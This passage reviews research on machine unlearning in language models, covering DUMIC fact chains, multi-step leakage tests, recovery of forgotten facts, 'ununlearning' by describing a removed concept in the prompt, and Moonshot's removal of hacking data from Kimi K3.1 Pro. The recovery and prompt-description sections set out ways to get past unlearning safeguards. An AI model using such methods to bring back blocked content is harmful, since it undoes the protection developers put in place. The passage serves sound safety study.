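These models are now old, and newer methods choose more carefully which facts to remove. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduced DUMIC, which searches for chains of facts that support the target. For example, a model can infer that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings because both are Arthur Weasley's children. The search uses both the model's answers and names decoded from its intermediate layers. DUMIC then finds a *minimum cut*, the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every chain it found. Facts in which the model has more confidence get higher weights.

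They tested this on relationships from the Harry Potter books, using two models with about 30 billion parameters each. The targets were the 100 known facts with the most supporting chains. The forgetting score for a chain is 1 if the model now gets any of its facts wrong. Otherwise, it is the proportional fall in confidence for the chain's weakest fact. Retention is the share of nearby facts on which the model's answer stayed the same. With a method that also trains on text to keep, the results were:

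| Facts removed | Forgetting, Qwen3.5-27B | Retention, Qwen3.5-27B | Forgetting, Gemma4-31B | Retention, Gemma4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| Targets and the minimum cut | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.583 | 0.844 |

On Qwen, the cut produced most of the forgetting with a small part of the damage. On Gemma, it broke far fewer chains. The search may explain the difference, since the cut can only break chains that the search has found. For Gemma, the search found about half as many valid chains as a reference graph built from the books contained, compared with about four fifths for Qwen.

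Removing more facts at once also made the method less effective. Averaged over five unlearning methods on Qwen, the forgetting score fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. Wang, Niu and colleagues think poorer coverage of the extra targets may partly explain the drop.

The score measures whether the premises survive but doesn't test whether the model can deduce the target from them, so it may overstate the danger from chains the model couldn't follow. It could also miss chains that are absent from the reference graph.

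### Questions that take several steps

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested reasoning directly, but mostly reasoning from the forgotten fact rather than to it. Their questions use that fact as a hidden step. For example, if a model was meant to forget that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, they might ask on which continent he held citizenship. A correct answer suggests that the fact is still in the network, rather than that the model has rebuilt it from other facts, but the model could also guess "Europe" without knowing the country.

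They wrote questions with six logical structures and tested six unlearning methods on three models. Forget quality is the percentage fall in accuracy, so 100 means that the model no longer gets any question right, and a negative number means that it does better than before. Some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Method | Direct question | Chain of facts | Elimination | Backwards from a false consequence |
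|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 33.3 | 88.6 |
| Negative preference optimization | 71.9 | 60.6 | 31.4 | 26.8 |
| Task vector | 59.0 | 63.5 | 34.9 | 27.6 |
| Representation misdirection | 22.0 | 33.0 | 81.3 | 10.6 |
| PALU | 21.0 | 11.3 | 78.6 | 14.6 |
| Attention shifting | 5.8 | −16.3 | 71.0 | −43.9 |

A method's score on direct questions is a poor guide to its score on other question types. The task-vector method looks about equally good on direct questions and chains, but the model lost less than half as much accuracy when it had to reason backwards. Elimination questions were hard for the first three methods and easy for the rest. Most earlier benchmarks used only direct questions and chains, so they would miss both patterns.

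Qian and colleagues also tried to recover forgotten facts without giving the model any new information. After gradient ascent on the same model, three recovery methods restored 42% to 86% of the answers to direct questions and 56% to 89% of the answers to multi-step questions. Answers to multi-step questions were also easier to recover in most of the other tests.

No method combined thorough forgetting, resistance to recovery and intact reasoning. In one set of results for Llama, PALU, which concentrates on the first words of an answer, reached a forget quality of 93% but halved the model's score on general reasoning tasks. Representation misdirection kept 99% of the reasoning score but left the facts easy to recover. One would expect this trade-off if inference helps to bring facts back, but damage to the network from crude training could also produce it.

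### Describing the forgotten concept in the prompt

Users can also supply the removed combination in the prompt. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that builds its concepts from simple features. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Even if a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, the model still has the concept of a cat, and it still has "big" and "striped" because zebras require them. A user can then get the model to reason about tigers again by describing a big, striped cat.

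Shumailov and colleagues call this *ununlearning*. It relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn a task or definition from the prompt. It would work even on a model that never saw a tiger in training, so better unlearning methods can't prevent it. They conclude that developers who want to block a topic also need to filter prompts and outputs, and they expect those filters to have limits too.

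The argument is convincing for combinations that are easy to describe. A user can define a cat sketch in two words, so a model that lost only a special name for it would lose almost nothing. The argument is weaker when the user doesn't know the missing piece. Someone looking for a stranger's date of birth, for example, can't supply it in the prompt. The benefit of unlearning therefore depends on how much a user has to supply, which Shumailov and colleagues don't measure. They also limit their claim to blocking content and exclude unlearning for privacy.

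### Skills with good and bad uses

A broader objection is that unlearning can't remove a dangerous capability and keep the benign ones, because they are nearly always the same capability. For example, writing secure software requires understanding how software fails, and an attacker can use that understanding too. Similar points apply to medicine, chemistry and even following instructions accurately. Bogen and colleagues' high-school chemistry curriculum is an example.

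The objection is that breaking any supporting chain means removing something valuable. This is plausible for general skills, which support many useful things at once. It is less plausible for a capability that also depends on a few specialised facts with hardly any other use. Removing one of those facts would break the chain with little other loss, provided that the model can't deduce the fact and the user can't easily look it up. The objection therefore has to be checked case by case for capabilities that rest on particular knowledge.

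Isolated facts are the clearest exception. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, no rule leads to a person's job or year of birth, so the minimal set for "Sloane Lee was born in 1908" is that one fact, and superficial and deep unlearning are the same. Even when gradient ascent deeply removed family facts, the Llama models kept more than 80% of the biographical facts, compared with about 60% of the family relationships. Facts with few connections to the target are evidently easier to preserve.

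Isolation is a matter of degree, however. In the same benchmark, children usually share a parent's birthplace, and their year of birth depends on their mother's. If a model forgets both facts about someone, it can therefore often guess the birthplace from a parent's but can only estimate the year. Private details, rare names and obscure passages are better candidates for removal than well-connected facts, but a developer should still check whether the model can guess them from what else it knows.

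### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A recent attempt to limit a dual-use skill comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. On the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, the results were:

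| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

Removing the material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five sixths of the unfiltered version's improvement over K3.

One would expect this if the model could rebuild the skill from general ability. K3.1 Pro had much more training than K3, and better programming and planning would help it find flaws even without examples of attacks.

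The result doesn't prove this, because the model may never have lost the relevant knowledge. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum, explains that Moonshot removed the data from mid-training and from the reinforcement-learning tasks, but didn't repeat the original pretraining. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) also describes the new model as built on the same base as K3. The model could therefore still have whatever the base learned about attacks in pretraining, and later training may have made that knowledge easier to use. The filter may also have missed some material, and some of the test's tasks may need little beyond ordinary programming.

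A stronger test would train two models from scratch, one with the material and one without, with the same amount of general training. If the filtered model still solved most of the tasks, and a search of its data found no examples of the skill, the most likely explanation would be that it had rebuilt the skill from its parts. The test should also measure defensive work, such as repairing flaws, to show how much useful skill the filter removed along with the harmful skill.
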